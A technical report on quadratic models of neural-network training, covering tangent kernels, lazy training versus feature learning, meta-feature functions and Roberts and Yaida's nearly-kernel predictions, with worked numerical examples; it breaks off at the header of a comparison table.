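# Quadratic models of feature learning, and where they stop matching neural networks

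## Linear models, tangent kernels and the meaning of feature learning

A quadratic model depends on its trainable parameters through a linear term plus a quadratic term. Theorists study such models because neural networks are hard to analyse, and linear models are easy to analyse but leave out how a network changes its features as it trains. A linear model only combines a fixed list of features of its input, and a quadratic term is the smallest addition that lets those features change. Quadratic models also approximate a network near its initial parameters, as a parabola approximates a smooth curve near a point. It is easiest to see what the quadratic term adds after looking at how a linear model trains and when a real network behaves like one.

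### Training a linear model

The trainable numbers of a model are its weights, collected in a list θ. Given an input x, such as an image turned into numbers, the model computes an output z(x; θ). The training data supply n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a target yᵢ, and the residual rᵢ = z(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ is the error on example i. Squared loss sums up all the errors in one number:

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ²

Gradient descent lowers the loss L in repeated small steps. The gradient of L points in the direction of steepest increase, so each step moves the weights θ the opposite way: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)). The learning rate η scales the size of each step.

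In a linear model the output is z(x; θ) = θ·φ(x), where the feature function φ maps the input x to a vector of the same length as θ. The model is linear in the weights θ but need not be linear in x. With φ(x) = (1, x, x²), for example, it fits parabolas to data. With φ(x) = x it is ordinary linear regression, which, as Halverson (2026) remarks in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, fails on any interesting non-linear problem. A richer φ can fix this while keeping the model linear, but someone has to choose it before training starts.

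The whole course of training follows from a short calculation. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is φ(x), so the gradient of the loss is Σⱼ rⱼφ(xⱼ). One step of gradient descent therefore changes the output on xᵢ by −η Σⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) rⱼ. The targets stay put, so the residual changes by the same amount. If K is the n × n matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), then

r(t+1) = (I − ηK) r(t)

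The matrix K is the model's kernel, and it never changes because φ never changes. It is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so the residuals split into independent components, one for each eigenvector, and each step multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Components with larger eigenvalues shrink faster when the learning rate is small, and those with eigenvalue zero do not change.

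A component with a positive eigenvalue shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, and this limit is the critical learning rate:

η_crit = 2/λ_max

Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 4, so that the critical learning rate is 0.5. At η = 0.4, each step multiplies the corresponding error by −0.6, so the model overshoots the target every time but still converges. At η = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, and after ten steps the error has grown about 29-fold. Because K is constant, the factor stays the same and the error keeps growing. In *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compare linear models, which converge below the critical learning rate and diverge above it, with finite-width networks, which can still converge at some rates above it.

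### The tangent kernel of any differentiable model

For a general model f(x; θ), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights depends on the weights themselves. It still does the job that φ(x) does in a linear model, because a tiny change δθ in the weights moves the output by ∇f(x; θ)·δθ. That makes ∇f(x; θ) the effective feature of the input x at the current weights. The tangent kernel is the inner product of the effective features of two inputs:

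K(x, x′; θ) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and it is usually called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal update of the weights. If K is large and positive for two photographs, a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. K depends on the two examples, the current weights and how the network is parameterised.

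For small steps, the residuals follow almost the same rule as before, r(t+1) ≈ (I − ηK(t)) r(t), except that the kernel can now change over time. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, proved that a model has a constant tangent kernel if and only if it is linear in its weights, apart from an added fixed function of the input. A linear model clearly has a constant kernel. The converse is less obvious, because a constant kernel fixes only the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, which seems to leave the gradients free to rotate together as the weights change.

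For a nonlinear model, the critical learning rate is still defined as 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at the start of training. It is only a reference value in this case, and training at a higher rate does not necessarily diverge.

### Why very wide networks train almost as linear models

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation. The width of a hidden layer is the number of units in it. Jacot and colleagues started the weights as independent random numbers whose typical size does not depend on the width, and divided each weighted sum by the square root of the width. At finite width, the tangent kernel of such a network is random at the start and changes during training. They proved that as the width goes to infinity, the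 kernel converges to a non-random limit and stays constant throughout training.

This is surprising, since nothing about the activation has become linear. Liu and colleagues explain it with a network that has one hidden layer of m units and a single number x as input:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Here σ is a smooth activation, the outer weights vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, and only the inner weights wᵢ train. The derivative of f with respect to each inner weight is of order 1/√m. The squares of these m derivatives sum to order 1, so the gradient has length of order 1 at any width.

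Each wᵢ enters only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives of the output (its Hessian) is diagonal, with entries of order 1/√m. A diagonal matrix stretches a vector by at most the size of its largest entry. The output's curvature is therefore at most of order 1/√m in any direction, even though its many small first derivatives combine into a large slope.

Training has to change the output by order 1, and the gradient has length of order 1, so the weights must move a total distance of order 1 whatever the network's width m. Over that distance, the gradient and the kernel each change by only about 1/√m. Widening the network from 100 units to 10,000 cuts these changes by a factor of about ten.

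*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for deep networks. It compared a network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, which is a linear model. For learning rates below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), a slightly stricter limit than the critical rate, the gap between the two outputs stays within order 1/√(width) throughout training. The paper's experiments agreed with the theorem. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, the kernel's relative change fell even faster, roughly as 1/width. A wide residual network, a type of image classifier, also tracked its linear version closely when trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. But the match got worse as the dataset grew, so the width needed for a close match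 depends on the amount of data.

The name for this behaviour is lazy training, which comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They argued that width is not essential to it. For squared loss, training is lazy when the following quantity is much smaller than 1 at the start:

κ = (size of the residuals) × (size of the Hessian of the output) / (size of the gradient)²

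Multiplying a model's output by a large factor α, with the initial output set to zero, shrinks κ in proportion to 1/α. Almost any smooth model will then train like a linear one. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) summarises similar later results, in which the scale of the initial weights and the parameterisation determine whether a network trains like a kernel method.

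Liu and colleagues accept the criterion but reject a common explanation of why wide networks meet it. Rescaling makes κ small by making the residuals small relative to the model's scale. In the networks of Jacot and colleagues, the residuals are of ordinary size, and κ is small because the Hessian is small. Liu and colleagues also dispute the common claim that the weights of a wide network barely move. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but the total distance does not shrink with width. In lazy training, the weights move little only relative to the distance over which the gradient would change appreciably.

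Their analysis also gives exceptions. The tangent kernel changes during training at any width if the final output has a non-linear activation, or if a wide network has one narrow layer in the middle. It also changes under a different scaling of the layers, which lets infinitely wide networks learn features.

### Evidence from practical networks

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of image classifiers. They widened two standard convolutional networks and trained each twice on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once with α = 10⁷, which forces the network to behave linearly.

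| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Ordinary training beats linearised training by about 28 points for one network and 34 for the other, but not all of this gap comes from features that change during training. The linearised networks failed to fit even their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that many of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that errors along the corresponding eigenvectors hardly shrink in any reasonable time. Other linear methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the same task, and ordinary training beats those by nearer to 6 or 7 points. This smaller gap is still meaningful, and it fits their conclusion that networks which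 perform well are far from the lazy limit.

This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, who showed that a network can track its linear version if it is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough. Their result does not show whether the networks people prefer to use are in that regime. Measuring the kernel during training gives more direct evidence. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for small fully connected networks on three image datasets. The sum of the kernel's eigenvalues rose throughout training, while its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the network learns at an appreciable speed, fell for much of training. Past a certain width, the relative change in the sum declined roughly as width to the power −0.7 or −0.8. Kernel-like behaviour set in at a width of around 500 on the two easier datasets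 and around 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

Those widths are small by current standards. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B, a language model, are 14,336 units wide. This doesn't show that language models train lazily, because the experiments that located the threshold used little data and a different architecture. Linearisation gets worse with more data, so the threshold is probably much higher for models that train on trillions of words.

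### A working definition of feature learning

In feature learning, the effective features, and therefore the tangent kernel, change in response to the training data. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) defines training as lazy if the kernel's rate of change vanishes as the model grows, and as feature learning if the kernel changes on the same timescale as the loss. Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), treats fixed-kernel theory's inability to capture feature learning as its main conceptual limit.

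This report defines feature learning by changes in the tangent kernel, but many people use "features" to mean the activations of the hidden units. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that in very wide networks each unit of the last hidden layer barely changes while the layer as a whole changes substantially, so they consider the split between lazy training and feature learning too simple. Such a network can still be lazy by the kernel definition, because its activations may change without much effect on how examples influence one another. The kernel definition is more useful here because the kernel governs how the residuals shrink.

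Changing during training does not necessarily improve a kernel. If training doubled every entry of K, the effect would be the same as doubling the learning rate, and the model would have learned nothing about which inputs to treat as similar. A kernel can also adapt to noise in the training set. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fixed tangent kernels often outperformed finite-width networks, although conventional convolutional networks usually outperformed the kernels.

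The direction of the kernel's change matters because each training step shrinks the error fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. A kernel therefore helps when those eigenvectors lie close to the vector of training targets, a property usually called alignment. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that this alignment improves in gradient descent at large learning rates. Its theoretical analysis mainly covers two-layer networks without activations. Good alignment with the training targets does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

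Chizat and colleagues give an example in which moving features do help. They generated targets from a network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs, and trained a network of 50 units on 1,000 examples. With small initial weights, the units could turn towards the three directions that determined the targets, and the test error was low. As they increased the initial weights, training became lazy and the test error rose to that of the linearised model.

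### Three things called "quadratic"

The word "quadratic" causes much confusion in this literature because it can describe a model's output, its loss or its activation.

In a quadratic model, as Zhu and colleagues use the term, the output is a quadratic function of the weights θ, given by θ·φ(x) + ½ θᵀψ(x)θ, where ψ(x) is a fixed matrix for each input x. With ψ(x) taken to be symmetric, the effective feature is φ(x) + ψ(x)θ. This feature depends on θ, so the tangent kernel can change as the weights do.

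With a linear model θ·φ(x), the squared loss is a quadratic function of θ and has the same curvature everywhere. The model's tangent kernel is constant, and gradient descent diverges above the critical learning rate. With a quadratic model, the squared loss has degree four in the weights, and its curvature varies from place to place. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish their work from earlier studies of quadratic losses, in which the loss cannot first grow and then come back down at a large learning rate.

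Finally, some networks use an activation that squares its input, σ(u) = u². In the one-hidden-layer network above, this choice gives

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ² x²

If we train only the inner weights wᵢ, this network is a quadratic model with φ(x) = 0 and a diagonal ψ(x) whose entries are 2vᵢx²/√m. If we also train the outer weights vᵢ, each term contains the product vᵢwᵢ², so the output is cubic in the weights and the network is no longer a quadratic model. A two-layer network with no activation is also a quadratic model when both layers are trained, because it multiplies inner weights by outer weights. Its output is quadratic in the weights but linear in the input.

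## How a quadratic model is built and how its features move

A quadratic model adds to the linear model θ·φ(x) a term in which the weights multiply one another. If a separate number ζ sets the strength of that term, the output is

z(x; θ) = θ·φ(x) + (ζ/2) θᵀψ(x)θ

In a model with P weights, the meta-feature function ψ maps each input x to a P × P matrix. When ζ = 0, the quadratic model reduces to the linear model. The designer fixes φ, ψ and ζ before training, and training changes only the weights θ.

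In components, the quadratic term is (ζ/2) Σⱼₖ θⱼθₖψⱼₖ(x), a sum over all pairs of weights. The entries ψⱼₖ and ψₖⱼ multiply the same product θⱼθₖ, so we can take ψ(x) to be symmetric without losing any models. The factor ½ makes up for counting each pair twice.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) explains that a quadratic model differs from a linear model with each product θⱼθₖ as a separate weight, because the same weights appear in the linear and quadratic terms, so the products cannot vary independently of them. With a single weight, the output is θφ(x) + (ζ/2)θ²ψ(x). A linear model with the two features φ and ψ could combine them with any coefficients a and b, but the quadratic model can only use pairs on the parabola b = ζa²/2.

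### Effective features and their kernel

Suppose the weights change from θ to θ + δ. Multiplying out the definition gives

z(x; θ + δ) = z(x; θ) + δ·[φ(x) + ζψ(x)θ] + (ζ/2) δᵀψ(x)δ

The bracket is the effective feature:

φᴱ(x; θ) = φ(x) + ζψ(x)θ

A simple example is a model with two weights, θ = (a, b), and output z = a + bx + ζabx². Here φ(x) = (1, x), and ψ(x) has x² in its two off-diagonal entries. The effective features are 1 + ζbx² and x + ζax². If ζ = 0.1 and training moves b from 0 to 3, the first feature changes from the constant 1 to the parabola 1 + 0.3x².

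When the weights change by δ, the effective feature changes by exactly ζψ(x)δ, which is linear in δ. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes this as a hierarchy. The effective features evolve like the output of a linear model, with ψ in the role usually played by φ, so the book calls ψ a meta-feature function.

The tangent kernel therefore has a constant part, a part linear in θ and a part quadratic in θ:

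K(x, x′; θ) = φ(x)·φ(x′) + ζ[φ(x)·ψ(x′)θ + φ(x′)·ψ(x)θ] + ζ² θᵀψ(x)ψ(x′)θ

### One step of gradient descent

Under squared loss, a step of gradient descent changes the weights by δ = −η Σⱼ rⱼφᴱ(xⱼ; θ). Substituting this δ gives three exact updates:

| Quantity | Change in one step |
|---|---|
| Output z(x) | −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)rⱼ + (ζ/2) δᵀψ(x)δ |
| Effective feature φᴱ(x) | ζψ(x)δ |
| Kernel K(x, x′) | ζ[φᴱ(x)·ψ(x′)δ + φᴱ(x′)·ψ(x)δ] + ζ² δᵀψ(x)ψ(x′)δ |

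*A Minimal Model of Representation Learning* (Roberts, 2021), a talk based on the book, gives the first two. The third follows from multiplying two updated features together.

Every term in the last two rows contains ζψ, so the features and the kernel never change if ζψ(x) is zero for all inputs. If ζψ(x) is nonzero for some input, both depend on the weights. The squared length of that input's effective feature, K(x, x; θ), then grows without limit as the weights move farther in any direction that ψ(x) does not send to zero. Gradient descent generally moves the features in this case, but a particular step can leave them unchanged, for example when all the residuals are zero, and the terms in the kernel's update sometimes cancel.

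The output also has a new term, of order η². *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) estimates its size for models with random coefficients. If the entries of ζψ have variance 1, the new term in the first step is about ½ησD times as large as the linear one, where σ is the typical size of a residual and D is the number of training examples. The new term therefore matters most when the learning rate or the residuals are large. With 60 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the two terms are equal in size when σ is about 0.33.

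### A worked example with two weights

The simplest useful case is f = uv, a model with two weights and no input. It fits the definition with θ = (u, v), φ = 0, ζ = 1 and a matrix ψ that has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. The effective feature is (v, u), because changing u moves the output at rate v and changing v moves it at rate u. The kernel is a single number, K = u² + v².

Let u = 0.5 and v = 1, with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 0.5, the residual is r = −1.5 and the kernel is 1.25. Each weight moves by −ηr times its own effective feature:

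u: 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.65

v: 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.075

The new output is 0.65 × 1.075 = 0.69875. A linear model with the same starting output and features would reach 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 0.6875. The difference of 0.01125 is the η² term, which is the product of the two weight changes, 0.15 × 0.075. The kernel has risen from 1.25 to about 1.578.

The gap in the output is small after one step, but the larger kernel speeds up all the later ones:

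| Step | u | v | Output | Kernel | Output of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 1.075 | 0.699 | 1.578 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.790 | 1.160 | 0.916 | 1.969 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 1.245 | 1.140 | 2.389 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 1.108 | 1.390 | 1.540 | 3.160 | 1.231 |

By the time the output reaches 2, the kernel is about 4.06, more than three times its starting value.

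Whether the kernel grows or shrinks depends on the target. In one step, it changes by −4ηrf + η²r²K. The first term dominates here, and it is positive when the output has to grow and negative when it has to shrink. If the target were 0.2 instead of 2, the first step would lower the kernel from 1.25 to about 1.19. The kernel of a linear model with the same starting point would stay at 1.25 for either target.

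### Why the quadratic term is the smallest addition

Roberts and Yaida call the quadratic model a minimal model of representation learning, which this report calls feature learning. They arrived at it by studying networks with large but finite width. The tangent kernel of such a network changes during training because the network's output has a nonzero second derivative with respect to the weights, and the statistics of that derivative are complicated. They wanted to keep the second derivative and remove the rest of the network.

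Any model that depends smoothly on its weights θ can be expanded as a Taylor series in them. The model's features are its derivative with respect to the weights. If we stop after the linear term, the features are φ(x), which training cannot change. If we stop after the quadratic term, they are φ(x) + ζψ(x)θ, so they depend on the training data through the trained weights. Features can move without a cubic term, which would make the meta-features ψ(x) move as well.

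This argument is sound, but "minimal" refers only to the order of the polynomial, not to the number of weights. For example, the model sin(θx) has an infinite Taylor series but only one weight, and its effective feature, x cos(θx), changes with that weight.

A linear model with 1,000 weights needs 1,000 fixed feature functions. A quadratic model with the same number of weights needs another 500,500 distinct fixed meta-feature functions. Roberts and Yaida argue that this does not make the model correspondingly more flexible, because the number of weights available for fitting the data has not changed. They see the meta-features as a constraint on how the features can move, and think it plausible that there will be less overfitting if the constraint suits the task, but they do not test this.

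*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* makes the condition on the task more precise by considering how the error on new data changes when ζ rises slightly from zero. The error falls if the quadratic term's contribution to the predictions tends to have the opposite sign to the linear model's errors, and rises if the signs tend to agree. Simple datasets of either kind are easy to construct, so the ability to learn features does not by itself make a model more accurate.

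### What the minimal model leaves out

A quadratic model's features change during training, but its meta-features, the matrix ψ(x), stay fixed, so the same rule always converts a change in the weights into a change in the features. In a real network, the second derivative also depends on the weights. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge this and conclude that even the leading effects of finite width require a cubic term.

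The basic model also keeps its outputs separate, which matters for something like a digit classifier with ten outputs. Each output i has its own list of weights θᵢ, and all ten share the same φ and ψ:

zᵢ(x) = θᵢ·φ(x) + (ζ/2) θᵢᵀψ(x)θᵢ

The effective features for output i depend only on θᵢ, and squared loss is a sum of separate errors, one for each output. The targets for one digit therefore don't affect the features the model uses for another. In a network with a shared hidden layer, by contrast, learning to recognise a 7 can change the units that also help to recognise a 1.

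Roberts and Yaida left out this mixing between outputs to keep the calculations simple. To restore it, they have all the outputs share one list of weights θ and give each output its own feature and meta-feature functions, φᵢ and ψᵢ. A change in θ that reduces the error on one output then generally moves the features of the others.

### Two ways to obtain a quadratic model

One way to build a quadratic model is to choose φ and ψ directly, as in the model a + bx + ζabx². The functions can be designed for a task or chosen at random. Agarwala and colleagues drew all the coefficients of some of their models at random, for instance with 120 weights and 60 training examples, to find out which behaviours can occur without network structure. For a model built this way, the quadratic formula is exact however far the weights move.

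The other way is to expand a network f around its initial weights θ₀. Zhu and colleagues define their "neural quadratic model" as the first three terms of the Taylor series:

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀) + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(x; θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

The second-order Taylor model of the network around θ₀ is a quadratic model in θ − θ₀, plus a fixed function of the input that has no effect on the features. It has φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) and ζψ(x) = H(x; θ₀), where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the weights. The model is reliable only while the weights stay close enough to θ₀.

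Changing the point from which we measure the weights changes φ but not ψ. In the example f = uv, φ is zero if we measure from zero, but it is (1, 0.5) if we measure from the starting values u = 0.5 and v = 1. The outputs, the effective features and the kernel are the same either way.

The second approach doesn't require anyone to design ψ, but ψ can be very large. For a network with a million weights, each input has about 500 billion distinct second derivatives. For larger networks, researchers avoid storing the matrix of these derivatives and compute only its product with a given vector, as Agarwala and colleagues did for a network that classifies small photographs.

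A two-layer network with ReLU activations shows what the expansion keeps. The ReLU activation passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. Zhu and colleagues worked out the second-order Taylor model of a network with m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs. Collecting their terms gives

g(x) = (1/√(md)) Σᵢ vᵢ (uᵢ·x) sᵢ(x)

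Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the inner and outer weights of unit i, and sᵢ(x) is 1 if the unit was on for input x at the start of training and 0 if it was off. Training changes the weights, but the pattern of on and off units stays fixed. In the real network, a unit switches on or off for some inputs as its inner weights change.

With a single training example, the residual and kernel of g follow the same updates as those of f = uv, except that the terms from ψ carry an extra factor of |x|²/(md), which is 1/m when |x|² = d. In a network with 1,000 hidden units and the same initial output, target and kernel as the example above, the first step would raise the kernel by about 0.0003 instead of 0.33. This agrees with the roughly 1/width decline that Lee and colleagues measured in deeper networks. Roberts and Yaida find that in deep networks the corresponding small parameter is the ratio of depth to width,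 so features move more in a deeper network of the same width.

### A network that is exactly quadratic

For a two-layer linear network, meaning one without activations, the second-order expansion involves no approximation. The output is

f(x) = vᵀUx = Σᵢₖ vᵢUᵢₖxₖ

The matrix U holds the inner weights and the vector v the outer ones. Each term of the output contains exactly one weight from each layer, so the second derivative with respect to two weights in the same layer is zero. The second derivative with respect to vᵢ and Uᵢₖ is xₖ. None of the second derivatives depend on the weights, so the network is a quadratic model, with φ(x) = 0 and a matrix ψ(x) whose entries are either zero or components of the input. A third trainable layer would make every term a product of three weights, and the model would be cubic.

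Agarwala and colleagues also found the eigenvalues of ψ(x) for a single input. With m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs, m eigenvalues equal |x|, m equal −|x|, and the remaining m(d − 1) are zero. In the example f = uv, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, because uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)². The output curves upwards when the weights change in the same direction and downwards when they change in opposite directions.

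### A kernel that turns towards the target

In the example f = uv the kernel is a single number, so its growth has the same effect as a higher learning rate. To see a change in how similar two inputs are under the kernel, we need inputs with at least two dimensions. Replacing the weight u with a vector gives f(x) = v(u·x), a linear network with one hidden unit. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves the training of this model exactly in the limit of very small steps. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024) gives an exact solution for any number of hidden units.

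The derivative of the output is vx with respect to u, and u·x with respect to v. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = v² x·x′ + (u·x)(u·x′) = xᵀ(v²I + uuᵀ)x′

The first part, v²I, treats all input directions alike. The second part adds weight along u, so two inputs influence each other more if both have large components in that direction.

Suppose the target is 2x₁, which doesn't depend on the second coordinate, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 2 and 0. Training starts with v = 1 and u = (0.3, 0.4), so u points more along the second coordinate than the first. The residuals are −1.7 and 0.4. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes u to (0.47, 0.36) and v to 1.035. The last column of the table gives the end of training in the limit of small steps, where v² − |u|² stays at its starting value of 0.75.

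| | Start | After one step | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.47, 0.36) | (1.29, 0) |
| Angle between u and the target direction | 53° | 37° | 0° |
| Kernel of (1, 0) with itself | 1.09 | 1.29 | 4.07 |
| Kernel of (0, 1) with itself | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.41 |

At the start, the kernel is slightly larger for the irrelevant coordinate. By the end, it is 1.7 times as large for the relevant one, so errors in that direction shrink faster. Kunin and colleagues show that if the inputs are spread equally in all directions, u always stays in the plane containing its starting direction and the target direction. For almost every start, u ends up pointing along the target direction or exactly opposite to it, in which case v is negative.

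In this example, the kernel mostly grows and turns relatively little. Kunin and colleagues measure turning by a kernel distance that ignores overall scale. This distance is 0 if one kernel is a multiple of the other, and it is at most 1. Between the first and last kernels it is about 0.045, although the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues nearly triples.

Even this small change nearly disappears if training starts from different parameters that give the same initial outputs. Let v = 10 and u = (0.03, 0.04). Then u still turns all the way to the target direction, but it grows to a length of only about 0.2 because v is so large. The kernel remains dominated by v² ≈ 100, and its largest eigenvalue changes by less than 0.1% over training, so training is lazy even though the model is quadratic and ψ is the same as before.

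Kunin and colleagues find that features in linear networks change quickly only when the layers start out balanced, which here means that v² is close to |u|². This rule does not hold in ReLU networks, where starting with large outer weights makes the inner layer learn faster. This can speed up feature learning because rotating the inner weights also changes which inputs activate each unit.

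## Predictions of a trained quadratic model when the quadratic term is small

The squared loss of a quadratic model has degree four in the weights, so there is generally no formula for the weights that minimise it, as there is for a linear model. When ζ, the strength of the quadratic term, is small, the quadratic model's solution is close to the linear model's, and Roberts and Yaida calculate the first correction to the linear solution. Their result shows how learned features change the predictions on new inputs.

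A small example illustrates each step. It uses the model a + bx + ζabx² from the previous section, with both weights starting at zero, and a single training point with input x = 2 and target 5.

### Kernel regression

Gradient descent on a linear model moves the weights only along the features of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they end up in the form θ_lin = Σᵢ aᵢφ(xᵢ), with one coefficient for each training example. Suppose that the model has at least as many weights as examples and that the kernel matrix K is invertible. The model can then fit every target exactly, and the coefficients that do this are

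a = K⁻¹y

where y is the list of targets. Writing k(x, x′) for φ(x)·φ(x′), the prediction on a new input x is

z_lin(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) aᵢ

This method is kernel regression. It compares the new input with every stored training input, and the features enter only through their inner products.

In the example, φ(x) = (1, x), so k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. The kernel of the training input with itself is 5, so the single coefficient is 5/5 = 1. The weights are (1, 2), and the model predicts 1 + 2x, which is 3 at x = 1.

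### The first correction to the weights

When ζ is not zero, the weights θ_lin no longer fit the data, because the quadratic term adds something to every output. To first order in ζ, it adds

q(x) = (ζ/2) θ_linᵀψ(x)θ_lin

The weights therefore need a small correction θ_cor that cancels q on the training inputs, which means that φ(xᵢ)·θ_cor = −q(xᵢ) for each i. This is another linear regression with the same features and with −q(xᵢ) as the targets, so we already know how to solve it:

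θ_cor = −Σᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ)(K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ q(xⱼ)

Roberts and Yaida get the same answer by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The quadratic term adds three terms to that equation at first order, and two of them cancel because the linear solution already fits the training data.

The corrected prediction is

z(x) = z_lin(x) + q(x) − Σᵢⱼ k(x, xᵢ)(K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ q(xⱼ)

The last sum is the kernel regression prediction of q(x) from the values of q on the training inputs. The correction is therefore the part of q that kernel regression fails to predict. It is zero on the training inputs, where the model has to match the targets.

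In the example, q(x) = 2ζx², which equals 8ζ at the training input. Kernel regression extends that value to other inputs as 1.6ζ(1 + 2x), so

z(x) = 1 + 2x + ζ[2x² − 1.6(1 + 2x)]

At x = 1 the prediction changes from 3 to 3 − 2.8ζ, and at x = 3 it changes from 7 to 7 + 6.8ζ.

### The nearly-kernel formula

It is possible to remove the features from this formula too. Roberts and Yaida define a meta-kernel, which takes three inputs:

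μ(x; x′, x″) = ζ φ(x′)ᵀψ(x)φ(x″)

For a fixed first input x, it is an inner product of the features of the other two, with ψ(x) determining how much each pair of features counts. Since θ_lin is a sum of training features, q(x) = ½ Σᵢⱼ μ(x; xᵢ, xⱼ)aᵢaⱼ. Substituting this gives the nearly-kernel prediction:

z(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)aᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ [μ(x; xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σₗₘ k(x, xₗ)(K⁻¹)ₗₘ μ(xₘ; xᵢ, xⱼ)] aᵢaⱼ

The remaining errors are of order ζ². With 1,000 training examples, the kernel has a million entries on the training set and the meta-kernel has a billion, about half of them distinct. These counts depend only on the number of examples, so the formula can be practical for a model with far more weights than examples, provided μ takes little compute to evaluate.

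For the second-order Taylor model of a network f, the meta-kernel is ∇f(x′)ᵀH(x)∇f(x″), evaluated at the initial weights. Roberts and Yaida call this the differential of the neural tangent kernel, because it determines the kernel's first-order change in each step of gradient descent.

### Why the labels enter twice

The coefficients a = K⁻¹y are linear in the training labels y, so the predictions of kernel regression with any fixed kernel are also linear in the labels. If every label doubles, every prediction doubles, and if every label changes sign, so does every prediction.

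The nearly-kernel prediction also contains products aᵢaⱼ, so it is quadratic in the labels. The labels determine the weights, which determine both the features and how the model combines them. In the example with ζ = 0.05, a target of 5 gives a prediction of 2.86 at x = 1. Doubling the target to 10 gives 5.44, less than twice the original prediction, 5.72. A target of −5 gives −3.14 instead of −2.86, because the correction keeps its sign when the label changes sign.

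### Why the training algorithm matters

The example has one equation for two weights, a + 2b + 4ζab = 5, so infinitely many pairs (a, b) fit the training data. This is also true when ζ = 0, but then every step of gradient descent is along the same feature, (1, 2), so training from zero leads to the same weights at any learning rate below the critical one.

In the quadratic model, the effective feature of the training input is (1 + 4ζb, 2 + 4ζa). As the weights (a, b) grow from zero to about (1, 2), the feature changes from (1, 2) to about (1 + 8ζ, 2 + 4ζ). The final weights depend on how far they moved before and after the feature changed direction, and therefore on the step size.

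Roberts and Yaida also solve the model for gradient descent starting from zero weights. After some simplification, their solution is the nearly-kernel prediction plus one more term:

Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ [μ(xᵢ; x, xⱼ) − Σₗₘ k(x, xₗ)(K⁻¹)ₗₘ μ(xᵢ; xₘ, xⱼ)]

All of the dependence on the algorithm is in the coefficients Cᵢⱼ, which are also quadratic in the labels. For a single training example whose kernel with itself is k, there is just one coefficient:

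C = (y/k)² (1 − ηk)/(2 − ηk)

The solution derived above, which Roberts and Yaida call direct optimisation, has C = 0 and keeps the weights in the span of the starting features. In the example, gradient descent agrees with this solution to first order at a learning rate of 0.2, where a single step takes the weights to (1, 2) before the feature has turned. With smaller steps, the feature turns while the weights are still moving towards the target.

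The table compares four ways of fitting the same example. In each case the linear prediction at x = 1 is 3. The exact predictions come from solving for the weights without assuming that ζ is small.

| Method | First correction at x = 1 | First-order prediction, ζ = 0.05 | Exact prediction, ζ = 0.05 |
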